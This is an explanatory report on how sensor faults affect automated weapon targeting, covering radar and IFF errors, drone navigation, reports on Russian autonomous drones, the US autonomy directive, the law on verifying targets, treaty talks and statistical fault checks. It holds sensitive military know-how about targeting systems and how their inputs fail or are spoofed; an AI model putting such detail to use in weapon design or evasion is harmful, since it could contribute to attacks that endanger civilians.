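# Sensor failure in automated targeting: detection, classification on incomplete evidence, degraded modes and operator alerts

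## How automated targeting uses sensors and how those sensors fail

Automated targeting is the use of software to find objects, work out what they are and, in some weapons, attack them. Air-defence crews have relied on it for decades because a missile can arrive before people can plot its course by hand. Small attack drones now run versions of it on computers that fit in one hand. The software depends entirely on data from radar, cameras, navigation receivers, identification signals and radio messages. When an input fails, the software may stop, or it may continue with less information or false information.

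*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality". The causes it lists include human error, software faults, degraded communications, jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (replacing a signal with a false one) and decoys. The definition therefore covers both accidental faults, such as a corroded connector, and deliberate interference by an enemy.

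### From detection to engagement

Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that the US Army and its allies use against aircraft and missiles, detects and tracks objects by radar. The radar sends out pulses and receives their echoes. An echo that stands out from the background noise is a detection, and its delay gives the object's distance as c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo after 400 microseconds puts the object 60 km away. The software then predicts where the object should be at the next look, searches a small region around that point, and corrects its estimate with whatever echo it finds there. This running estimate of one object's position and motion is called a track.

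Classification assigns the track to a type. Something falling steeply at several times the speed of sound is probably a ballistic missile, while something cruising level at 250 metres per second could be an airliner or a bomber. Identification is a separate step that determines whether the object is friendly, neutral, civilian or hostile. Patriot sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a coded radio signal that friendly transponders answer automatically, and the crew also weighs flight corridors and reports from other units. In the last step, engagement, either a crew member orders the shot or, in automatic mode, the system fires at tracks that meet its rules unless the crew intervenes.

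A loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area before attacking, combines these steps. A recent example is the V2U, a Russian drone whose abilities are known mainly from Ukrainian military intelligence. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) repeats this account with the caveat "if these reports are true". In a camera-guided munition of this kind, a recognition program marks a patch of the image and gives it a label and a score, so detection and classification happen at once. Tracking means following that patch from frame to frame. Identification is hardly a separate step, because trucks and people on foot rarely carry transponders and the software has to infer "hostile" from an object's appearance and location.

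That makes knowing its own position more important for the munition than for a battery parked on a surveyed site. If the munition's navigation is off by two kilometres, a search area that planners drew around enemy trenches may lie over a village.

### What each input contributes

Radar measures an object's distance, its direction and, from the change in the echo's frequency, how fast it is approaching or receding. It works at night and through cloud. But an echo doesn't show which country an object belongs to, and it gives only a rough indication of size. Two aircraft flying close together can return a single echo, radar can't detect objects hidden behind hills, and birds, rain and wind turbines produce detections that the software has to filter out.

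A visual camera shows shape and markings, such as the red cross on the side of an ambulance. It needs light and clear air, and a single camera measures direction much better than distance. An infrared camera detects heat, so it works in the dark and a warm engine stands out. The contrast fades when the object and the ground are at similar temperatures, and painted markings may disappear. Neither camera shows what people intend, and from a kilometre up, a pickup loaded with pipes can look much like one loaded with rockets.

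Satellite and inertial navigation locate the weapon but give no information about the target. A satellite receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites to work out its position and the precise time, but the signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, and interference easily drowns them out. An inertial unit needs no outside signal. It measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up to calculate speed and position, so its errors accumulate too. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of roughly ½bt² after t seconds. With an illustrative b of 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

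Some drones navigate by camera instead. Kohanets reports in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, citing the intelligence release, that the V2U compares live pictures with stored photographs of the terrain because Ukraine interferes with satellite navigation. The method presumably works less well when the ground looks different from the photographs, for example after snowfall or heavy shelling.

IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, but it may also be a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, an outdated code or a hill blocking the signal, or a civilian aircraft not equipped to answer a military challenge.

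A data link is a radio channel that carries tracks, orders and approvals between units. It can let a crew see far beyond the range of its own radar, and for a drone it may be the only way a person can refuse an attack. But a track received over the link is only as reliable as the sensor that produced it, and the message may not identify that sensor. Two units can each report a hostile aircraft because of the same radar operator's mistake.

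### How an input goes bad

Some faults announce themselves and others look exactly like normal operation.

| Fault | Example | Does it normally come to notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | A camera stops sending pictures | Yes, because software can count missing messages, unless it fills the gap with the last value it received |
| Noisy | Heavy rain scatters a radar's readings | Usually: the track jitters and its margin of error grows, though heavy smoothing can hide both |
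| Biased | A radar reads every distance 300 m too long | Seldom from that radar alone, since its readings are steady and plausible |
| Stale | A data link delivers a position several seconds late | Only if the message carries its time of measurement and the software checks it |
| Misaligned | Two radars differ by half a degree about where north lies | Sometimes: one aircraft may show up as two tracks |
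| Attached to the wrong track | One aircraft's IFF reply lands on its neighbour | Seldom, because every sensor is working |
| Jammed | Interference drowns a navigation signal | Usually, as a loss or a burst of noise, which the crew may take for a breakdown |
| Spoofed | A false signal replaces a navigation signal | Often not, if the false position is plausible |

Small faults in timing and alignment can cause software to match a reading to the wrong object. A sensor misaligned by half a degree places an aircraft 60 km away about 520 metres from its true position. Delay can do more harm. Suppose two aircraft fly the same route at 250 metres per second, one a kilometre behind the other, and only the leader has a working transponder. The leader's IFF reply reaches the software four seconds late, and the software treats it as current. Each aircraft has flown a kilometre in that time, so the reply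 now matches the follower's position. The software therefore labels the follower "friend" and shows the leader, which answered the challenge correctly, as an aircraft that did not reply.

### Silent and common-cause failure

That example is a silent failure, in which the output is wrong or missing and the user gets no warning. No warning light comes on because no component has broken. A frozen camera picture is also a silent failure if nobody expects movement in the scene. Missing output is particularly hard to catch. A crew can question a strange symbol on the screen, but if the software has filtered out an aircraft as clutter, no symbol appears and the crew has no reason to suspect a mistake.

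The usual defence against sensor failure is to compare readings from different sensors. If a radar and a camera give different positions for the same object, at least one of them is wrong, and statistical fault tests set a threshold for how large a difference is acceptable. But comparison helps only when the sensors fail separately. In a common-cause failure, one event disables or corrupts several supposedly independent inputs, and their readings can match even though all of them are wrong.

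A little arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Say that each of two sensors misleads the software on one mission in 100, independently of the other. Both then mislead it together on one mission in 10,000. Now add a single event, a power fault or a bad software update, that corrupts both sensors on one mission in 1,000. Joint failure becomes about eleven times as frequent, roughly one mission in 900, and almost all of it comes from the shared event. Improving either sensor on its own would barely help. (The figures are invented; real ones are hard to obtain, since shared faults are rare and often come to light only after an accident.)

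Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because they lie outside the sensors. Satellite navigation often supplies time as well as position, so losing it can disrupt the timing of data-link messages. Fog degrades visual cameras and, if thick enough, infrared ones. Interference aimed at a drone's control link may also reach its navigation receiver.

The Russian V2U drone reportedly relies heavily on its camera. According to Calibre Defence, the camera and an onboard Nvidia Jetson computer could support navigation from stored images and target recognition. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that the drones use visual markings to coordinate in groups. If so, a dirty lens could simultaneously degrade the drone's estimate of its position, its view of the target and its coordination with nearby drones. The main alternative for finding its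 position is GPS, and *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the drone has only one GPS module.

### Levels of autonomy and the lost data link

The harm from a bad input depends partly on whether a person can still overrule the result. The US directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track, identify and rank potential targets, time the shot and home in by itself. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed so that operators can step in and stop an engagement, including after a weapon failure, before the damage becomes unacceptable.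 Patriot in automatic mode fits this description. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against weapons without meaningful human control, observes that the definition of an autonomous weapon is unchanged from the 2012 directive except that the word "human" no longer appears before "operator".

The wording leaves room for argument because one definition depends on what a weapon is intended to do and the other on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, so its users run it as a semi-autonomous weapon. Full autonomy is not new. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and attacks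 radar transmitters, arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon without camera-based recognition.

"Specific target group" is also loosely defined. The directive allows a particular formation of enemy tanks but rules out a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for single tanks nearby, and whether the commander's approval still covers whatever they hit. This is another stale-input problem, in which the outdated input is the commander's approval.

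The definitions are being revised. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days, but no new text appears to have become public by early October.

A lost data link affects each kind of weapon differently. A semi-autonomous drone with no selected target is not permitted to attack anything. If an operator has already selected a target, the drone may still be able to attack it. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a chosen target after losing their connection. Janes, the defence publisher, describes Ukrainian drones that attack pre-selected targets on their own so that jamming has less effect. A person has at least looked at the target in these cases, but nobody can call the drone back if, for example, a bus pulls up beside it.

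A distant operator can stop an operator-supervised weapon only while the link between them works. If the link is cut, the same software keeps selecting targets and nobody can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon may behave the same without a link, which is much of its military appeal, but then only the software can catch the faults in the table above. The directive requires a weapon that cannot keep within its commanders' intentions to break off the engagement or get new operator input. Without a link, it can only break off, and it has to detect the problem itself.

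A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone being used in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions.

### What the V2U reports establish

The evidence on the V2U has a similar gap. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, quoted by Hubina, says the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", and identifies its computer as a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin module. Ukraine is at war with the drone's maker, which is a reason for caution, but the directorate has access to wreckage, so its claims about parts are stronger than its claims about behaviour. A capable processor makes autonomous target selection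 possible but doesn't prove that it happened. Calibre Defence thinks the software could work if its developers trained it well, but expects "a lot of nuance" in that assessment.

Accounts also conflict over whether an operator can take control of the V2U. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, citing Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted drones that found none of the communication parts needed for operator control. Kohanets reports that operators can fly the V2U manually by camera over a Ukrainian mobile network. Different production batches might explain the discrepancy, though this is a guess. The answer affects how the V2U is classified, because a drone without a mobile link is autonomous from launch, while one with a usable link could be supervised by an operator, but only where it has coverage.

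Other reports suggest that this kind of software has worked unevenly. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes difficulties on both sides with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, including reported glitches in the autonomous lock-on of Russia's Lancet-3. It also describes a shift towards drones that operators control through an optical fibre. CSIS says Russia has kept revising how it deploys the V2U despite civilian casualties.

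On July 6, 2026, a different Russian drone, the Molniya, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian officials, and specialists who examined the wreckage, believe the drone chose its own target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, highlights the Nvidia minicomputer on board. Investigators can identify a computer from wreckage, but unless they also recover usable logs, they are unlikely to learn what the camera recorded in the last seconds, or whether the software misread a damaged picture or chose its target from a clear one.

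## Deciding what must be known before an attack is allowed

Wreckage seldom shows whether a weapon fired on good or bad data, so the weapon's designers have to decide beforehand what data it needs. They can start by listing each action the system takes, with the inputs that must be valid before the software proceeds.

### Inputs for each action

In a hypothetical example, an air-defence battery protects an airfield near a civilian air route. It has a search radar, a camera that works in visible and infrared light, an IFF interrogator (which sends a challenge and listens for replies), and a satellite navigation receiver backed by an inertial unit. A data link brings in a neighbouring battery's tracks and a live list of civilian flights. An operator must approve each shot.

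| Action | What the battery has to know | Inputs that must be valid |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Where it is, which way it faces and what time it is | A satellite fix that agrees with the inertial unit or a surveyed landmark; a north reference; a clock |
| Track | Where an object is and where it is heading | Fresh radar echoes and a clock |
| Nominate a target | That the object belongs to a type the battery may fire at | All of the above, plus a classification that the radar and one other sensor both support |
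| Recommend an attack | That the object is hostile, and neither friendly nor civilian | All of the above, plus an IFF interrogator that has recently heard a known friendly aircraft, current codes, the civilian flight list, and no unexplained conflict between them |
| Attack | That all this is still true of this object, and that the shot will not cause excessive harm on the ground | All of the above, checked again just before launch, plus the operator's order for this track and a working way to cancel |

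Tracking requires so little information that a battery can follow an object relative to its radar even when it has lost track of its own position. Each later step adds requirements, and losing the north reference blocks nomination and every step after it.

An input counts as valid here if it has arrived, is recent enough, has passed a health check and belongs to the object in question. A simple age limit is d / v, where d is the largest position error the battery can tolerate and v is the object's speed. If another aircraft may be only 500 metres away and the object flies at 250 metres per second, an IFF reply is invalid after two seconds. The four-second-old reply that labelled the wrong aircraft "friend" in the earlier example would fail this test.

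The IFF entry requires a recent reply from a known friend because a power light is little evidence that the interrogator works. An interrogator with a corroded antenna may power up normally but receive no replies, making every friendly aircraft appear silent.

The more inputs a battery needs before it can recommend an attack, the less often it can recommend one. Suppose a recommendation depends on five inputs, each valid 98% of the time and failing independently. All five are valid only 0.98⁵ of the time, or about 90%, so the battery can't recommend an attack for roughly a tenth of its time in service. If each input has an independent and equally dependable substitute, the battery can make recommendations about 99.8% of the time. But the substitutes cost money, and they can't share a clock, a power supply or a software library with the inputs they replace. Shortening the list is cheaper,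 but the law limits how far a designer can shorten it.

### The duty to verify a target

That limit comes mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in wars between states. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the treaty does not otherwise protect it. A military objective is, roughly, something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The duty to verify still binds the United States because it is also part of customary law, the unwritten rules that states consistently follow and accept as binding.

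*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study from the University of Exeter, divides this duty into four steps. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, decides whether the law allows an attack on such an object, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one considered in the earlier steps. Sari calls the last step individuation. It fails if an IFF reply is attached to the wrong track, even if the crew has done everything else well.

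The duty concerns the particular object, not its category. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't settle whether the shape in the camera is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The duty also continues until the engagement begins. Under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, being on an approved target list isn't enough, and the Norwegian manual requires attackers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. By the same reasoning, if the battery's radar loses an aircraft behind a hill and picks up another echo on the far side, the old camera picture and IFF result should not automatically carry over to the new echo.

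Verification already involves standards for sensors. NATO's targeting doctrine, as Sari describes it, sets these standards before any individual target is considered. They specify how accurate and timely detection systems must be, including limits on location error and on the smallest object that counts. The battery's table extends that practice to inputs that can fail during the mission.

Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack after deciding on it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. To apply this rule, a sensor must still be observing the target, and a person or system must be able to act on what it detects. If the battery's missile can't receive a message after launch, the last chance to apply the rule comes just before firing. A designer can then delay the launch,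 add a link to the missile or have the missile's own software abort when its evidence disappears.

The Israeli Harpy takes the last course. It searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library and, according to its manufacturer, breaks off automatically if the radar stops transmitting. Sari notes that the Harpy confirms its target by detecting a hostile emission, the feature that defines the target category. He contrasts it with a weapon modelled on Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and learned image features. Those features only stand in for what matters legally, so the quality of verification depends on how closely the two correspond. A dirty lens or poor light can weaken that correspondence even though the target has not changed.

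### How much doubt is too much

Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 requires an attacker in doubt to presume that the enemy is not using houses, schools, places of worship or other normally civilian objects for military action.

The rule on objects covers only doubt about how someone is using a known civilian object, but an air-defence crew is usually unsure whether the object is an airliner at all. That question falls mainly under the duty to verify, although the presumption about persons arguably still protects anyone on board.

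Several states have narrowed the presumptions or disputed that they bind everyone. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. France made a similar declaration about troop safety. Israel, which has not joined the Protocol, has accepted the presumption for objects only where the commander sees significant doubt, according to the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law.

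The United States went further and for years denied, including in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, that customary law contained such a presumption. A July 2023 revision of the manual instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revision narrowed the practical gap between the American position and the Protocol, regardless of whether customary law contains the presumption.

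There is no common standard for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari collects the national formulas: Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only when doubt is "substantial", Norway asks whether the object is more likely than not a lawful target, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and excludes attacks based on speculation. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is the strictest, requiring the attacker to seek more information even when doubt is slight. Many writers reject that as unrealistic because intelligence in war is almost never complete.

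Sari agrees with scholars who consider the search for one fixed threshold a mistake. On their view the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the risk of a wrong identification. A simple model shows how that could work. Let p be the probability that the object is a lawful target, M the harm of a mistaken attack and L the harm of letting a real attacker through. Holding fire has an expected harm of p × L and firing has one of (1 − p) × M, so firing does less harm on average only when

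p > M / (L + M).

If a mistake is nine times as bad as a missed attacker, the threshold is 90%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%.

The law contains no such formula, and there is a good reason not to program one in unaltered. If L is large enough, the threshold drops below 50%, and following the model would mean firing at something that is probably an airliner. A presumption of civilian status exists to prevent that, and the Norwegian test has the same effect because it rules out any attack below even odds. A specification for the battery could let the threshold rise with the number of lives at risk but never fall below a fixed floor. Someone with legal authority should choose that floor, not the software team.

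### When a sensor is known to be faulty

Applying these rules to a broken sensor takes some inference, but the duty to assess reliability is a fairly clear starting point. The US manual's first suggested precaution is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information used to identify a target. Under an international manual on air and missile warfare, sources must be reliable and up to date, and attackers should consider enemy disinformation, which would include spoofing. Under Danish guidance, it is preferable to have several independent types of information. A crew that knows its radar measures distances incorrectly but uses them without accounting for the error has skipped part of verification.

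Suppose the battery's software reports a 95% probability that an approaching object is a bomber, and the threshold for an attack is 90%. The 95% is correct only if the radar is working. The crew knows there is a 20% chance that a fault has made the readings useless, in which case the probability would be 50%. The overall probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%, which is below the threshold even though the screen still shows 95%.

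Sari argues that a system that withholds fire below a set confidence level implements the presumption of civilian status, because it does not treat the object as a military objective. I agree only in part, because the confidence score has to reflect the condition of the sensors. If the score stays high while the sensor data degrades, the threshold provides little protection.

Article 57 requires feasible efforts to verify a target, which may still produce a wrong result. What is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time, including military considerations such as the danger of waiting. If fog blocks the view of the battery's camera, nobody can require a clear picture from it, but the crew could still ask the neighbouring battery, call the aircraft by radio, check the flight list again or wait for the aircraft to come closer. Running out of ways to check doesn't make an attack lawful.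 If serious doubt remains, the rules on doubt still apply, and a sensor failure is not a good reason to relax them.

The case is harder when the crew doesn't know about the fault. Compliance with Article 57 depends on the information reasonably available to the people involved, so a crew unaware of a sensor failure may have complied even if it shot down an airliner. The position looks different if the software had detected the fault but had no way to display it, because the people who plan attacks are bound by the duty and also choose and deploy the equipment. It seems reasonable to treat an input-status display as one of the feasible precautions, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

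Lawyers also disagree about when verification can take place once the weapon chooses its own targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people, rather than a machine, must make the legal determinations. It says that since nobody intervenes after activation, people must assess every possible strike beforehand, across the whole area and period of operation, including reasonably foreseeable changes. Sari objects that at activation there is no specific object to verify. He concludes that the ICRC's argument, applied consistently, would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe.

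Under the ICRC's approach, sensor failure is foreseeable, so a commander must know before activation what the weapon will do when its camera or navigation fails. Under Sari's approach, the machine may perform parts of the verification itself if it can meet the standard that the law demands of people. But it must then also assess reliability, and a weapon that can't recognise bad input isn't equipped to do that. Sari adds that people must stay involved where they can feasibly verify with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. That last condition matters in a fast air attack, where the harm from delay may outweigh the benefit of a human check. It is a much weaker argument against human involvement when a drone can circle for another ten minutes.

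### What US policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the source of the previous section's definitions, requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive expressly does not require the safest course, which would be never to fire. A senior research official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures and no equivalent of the battery's table.

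The directive requires a weapon to break off or get new operator input when it can't stay within the intended limits of time, area and other conditions. After a sensor failure, asking the operator helps only if the operator has evidence that the software lacks. An operator who sees the same spoofed position on a screen can approve the attack again without adding any information. A useful request would identify the doubtful input and direct the operator to another source.

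The directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, that distinguishes their tasks from the system's, and that gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status". That could mean a health display for every input or a single green light, and the directive leaves the choice to the designer.

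Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the reviewers check that monitoring can catch changes in data inputs and other causes of failure. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, if they select and engage only materiel targets (equipment, not people). The invented battery would be exempt because its operator approves each shot. A battery that fires automatically at incoming missiles would probably be exempt too, although its crew has the least time to question a bad reading. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on failures, testing and interfaces.

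The 90-day deadline for revising the directive passed on September 3, counting from the date of President Trump's memorandum given in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 version, so outsiders cannot tell what any new text changes. Just Security's July recommendations concern definitions and would not add requirements for faulty sensors.

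A policy may have been revised even if no revision has been published. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon changed its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon also expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. That would leave less time to investigate a doubtful input, unless the software does the checking.

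The directive's 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out an approval process for weapons that choose and attack targets without further operator input. One official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive, but the text doesn't support such a broad claim.

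### The treaty talks

States have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) does the drafting.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, was provisional, and the group's members agreed that nothing was settled until everything was. The draft does not mention sensor failure, but some of its provisions would affect a weapon with failing sensors. It would prohibit the use of weapons whose effects in attack people can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also asks states to ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time and/or that the weapon can deactivate or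 destroy itself. The "and/or" matters when a data link fails, because a remote off-switch is then useless and the weapon would have to deactivate or destroy itself.

Other paragraphs call for understandable interfaces and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Most of this is phrased as what states "should" do. The draft also calls on states to limit a weapon's targets, duration and number of engagements, and to confine it to a defined perimeter. A weapon with a spoofed satellite position could leave that perimeter while its software calculates that it is still inside. Adding the words "valid position" to the requirement would close that gap.

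By June 2026 the text had become firmer in places. Sari reports that the earlier wording, that autonomous weapons "may only" be used in accordance with humanitarian law, was changed to "must only", with the support of every delegation. The June version also provides that the weapons' critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. "Reliable" could reasonably include how a weapon behaves when it loses an input, but the passages Sari quotes don't specify this.

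The group's final elements, from September 2026, went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva that November. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes them as "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations. Neither its summary nor news coverage of the conference mentions sensor failure. This is weak evidence that the elements omit it, because such accounts rarely go into technical requirements.

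Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to authorise one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. They argued that armies were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons and that further discussion without a negotiating mandate would achieve nothing. The ICRC also wants binding rules, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could matter a great deal for sensor failure if states had to show that a weapon behaves predictably when inputs are missing, as well as in normal operation.

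The conference agreed on less. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called that a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

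In earlier rounds, the United States, Russia and India argued against binding rules on the grounds that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Sari records that some delegations feared a broad definition would prohibit or regulate weapons that armies already use lawfully, which could include automatic air defences. Several also found the proposed standard of human judgment and control too vague and said it did not reflect an existing legal rule.

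The complaint that "appropriate" control is too vague has some force, because an engineer can't test whether a battery meets that standard. But vagueness is at least as good a reason to write more precise rules as to have none. A rule that a weapon may not attack once it has lost an input required for verification would be easier to test, and states could adopt it by treaty or as national policy.

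## Detecting a failed or inaccurate sensor

A rule against attacking without a required input works only if the software detects when that input has failed. Engineers use about seven kinds of check to detect such failures, and they usually run the ones that need the least computation first. Every check depends on something else being correct, such as a clock or a second sensor, and misses faults in whatever it depends on.

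### Checks on a single sensor

A self-test runs when the equipment starts up and often repeats in the background. The computer checks its memory and supply voltages, feeds a known signal into the receiver and compares the output with the expected value. This finds most broken parts. It doesn't find faults ahead of the point where the test signal enters, so ice on an antenna may leave the result unchanged. It also doesn't find errors in equipment that works as built, such as a radar pointing ten degrees away from where the crew thinks it is, or a program that correctly carries out a mistaken instruction.

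Plausibility limits reject readings that could not be real. The invented air-defence battery could reject a track that jumps two kilometres in a tenth of a second, or an aircraft flying below ground level. The limits must allow for everything that might appear, including fast missiles, so most wrong readings fall inside them. For example, a radar that overstates every distance by 300 metres never breaks a limit. If the speed limit is too tight, the software will ignore a real missile that flies faster than the software's designers expected.

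A related check looks for readings that are too steady. Real sensors jitter, so ten identical values in a row suggest that the software is reading an old number from memory. The same applies to a camera, whose pictures contain slight random noise even when nothing in the scene moves. (Images unlike anything in the recognition program's training data need other methods.)

An age check, such as the battery's two-second limit on IFF replies, works only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. If the sender's clock runs two seconds fast, a position that is three seconds old appears to be one second old and passes the check.

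### Comparing two sensors or three

To compare two sensors, the software needs to know how much disagreement is normal, because healthy ones also differ a little. Suppose the battery's radar typically measures distance with an error of 12 metres and a neighbour's radar with an error of 16 metres. (These are standard deviations, a measure of the usual spread.) If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

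√(12² + 16²) = 20 metres.

Now the two radars disagree by 60 metres. Dividing the squared disagreement by the squared spread gives a score of 60² / 20² = 9. When both radars are healthy and their errors follow a normal distribution, the score exceeds 6.63 on only 1% of checks, so a score of 9 is grounds for an alarm. The 6.63 threshold corresponds to a disagreement of about 51.5 metres.

The score doesn't show which radar is wrong. It also depends on the error figure entered for each radar. If a cautious engineer enters 30 metres for the first radar instead of 12, the combined spread becomes 34 metres, the same disagreement scores 3.1, and the software raises no alarm. Overstating a sensor's uncertainty therefore hides its faults. The comparison also assumes that both radars have measured the same aircraft. If they have measured two different aircraft flying close together, the score reflects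 a matching error and both radars may be working correctly.

With a third sensor, the software can identify one that disagrees with the other two. If three radars put an aircraft at 60.00, 60.02 and 60.40 kilometres, the third is probably wrong. A simple form of voting uses the middle value, here 60.02, without deciding which sensor has failed. The result stays within the range of the two good readings, however wrong the other sensor is.

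Voting fails when two of the three sensors are wrong in the same way. If crews aligned two radars using the same incorrect survey point, those two outvote the correct one, and the software may disconnect the only accurate sensor. Even when the software excludes the right sensor, only two remain, so it can detect the next disagreement but can't tell by voting which sensor is wrong.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

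The software can also compare a sensor's new reading with the value that its earlier readings predict. The difference between the two is called the innovation, and the innovation test divides its square by the variance that the software expects:

d² = (z − ẑ)² / S, where S = P + R.

Here z is the measured value, ẑ the predicted value, P the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor's errors. The calculation is the same as for two radars, with the prediction replacing the second radar. If the prediction's errors have a standard deviation of 12 metres and the radar's 16 metres, then S = 144 + 256 = 400, and an innovation of 60 metres again scores 9.

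If the software tests several quantities together, S becomes a matrix and the 1% threshold rises to 9.21 for two quantities and 11.34 for three. The matrix accounts for how accurately each quantity is measured, which matters because a radar usually measures distance far better than direction. A 60-metre difference from the predicted distance may be suspicious, while a 60-metre sideways difference at long range is routine.

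A high score can mean that the sensor has failed or that the object has turned. A fighter pulling five times the force of gravity moves about 98 metres off a straight path in two seconds, enough to fail the test even when the radar is working properly. An airliner rarely turns so sharply. Comparing tracks can help distinguish a sensor fault from a turn. If every aircraft on the screen shifts sideways at the same moment, the radar has probably moved, but if only one shifts, that aircraft has more likely turned.

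When a single reading differs too much from the prediction, software often discards it, increases P because the prediction is now less certain, and checks the next reading. This prevents it from losing track of an aircraft after one bad echo. But a larger P makes the test allow larger differences, so after several discarded readings in a row, the software can accept one that it would have rejected at the start.

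### False alarms and missed faults

At one check a second, a 1% false-alarm threshold produces 36 false alarms an hour from a healthy sensor. If real faults occur once in 1,000 hours, the crew will see 36,000 false alarms for each real fault and will very likely start ignoring the alarms.

A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after three failed checks in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening with a working sensor at any moment is 0.01³, or one in a million. That gives about 0.004 false alarms an hour, or roughly four for every real fault. But the errors may not be independent. For example, radar echoes off a hangar can distort several consecutive readings in the same direction. If one failed check gives the next a 50% chance of failing too, the same rule produces about nine false alarms an hour.

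The rule also delays the alarm. The table shows the delay for a constant error, assuming the 20-metre spread from the example and one check per second.

| Constant error | Share of single checks that fail | Average number of checks until three fail in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 14% | about 410 |
| 60 m | 66% | about 7 |
| 90 m | 97% | about 3 |

On average, a 60-metre error goes unreported for about seven seconds and a 30-metre error for nearly seven minutes. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 1.75 kilometres in seven seconds.

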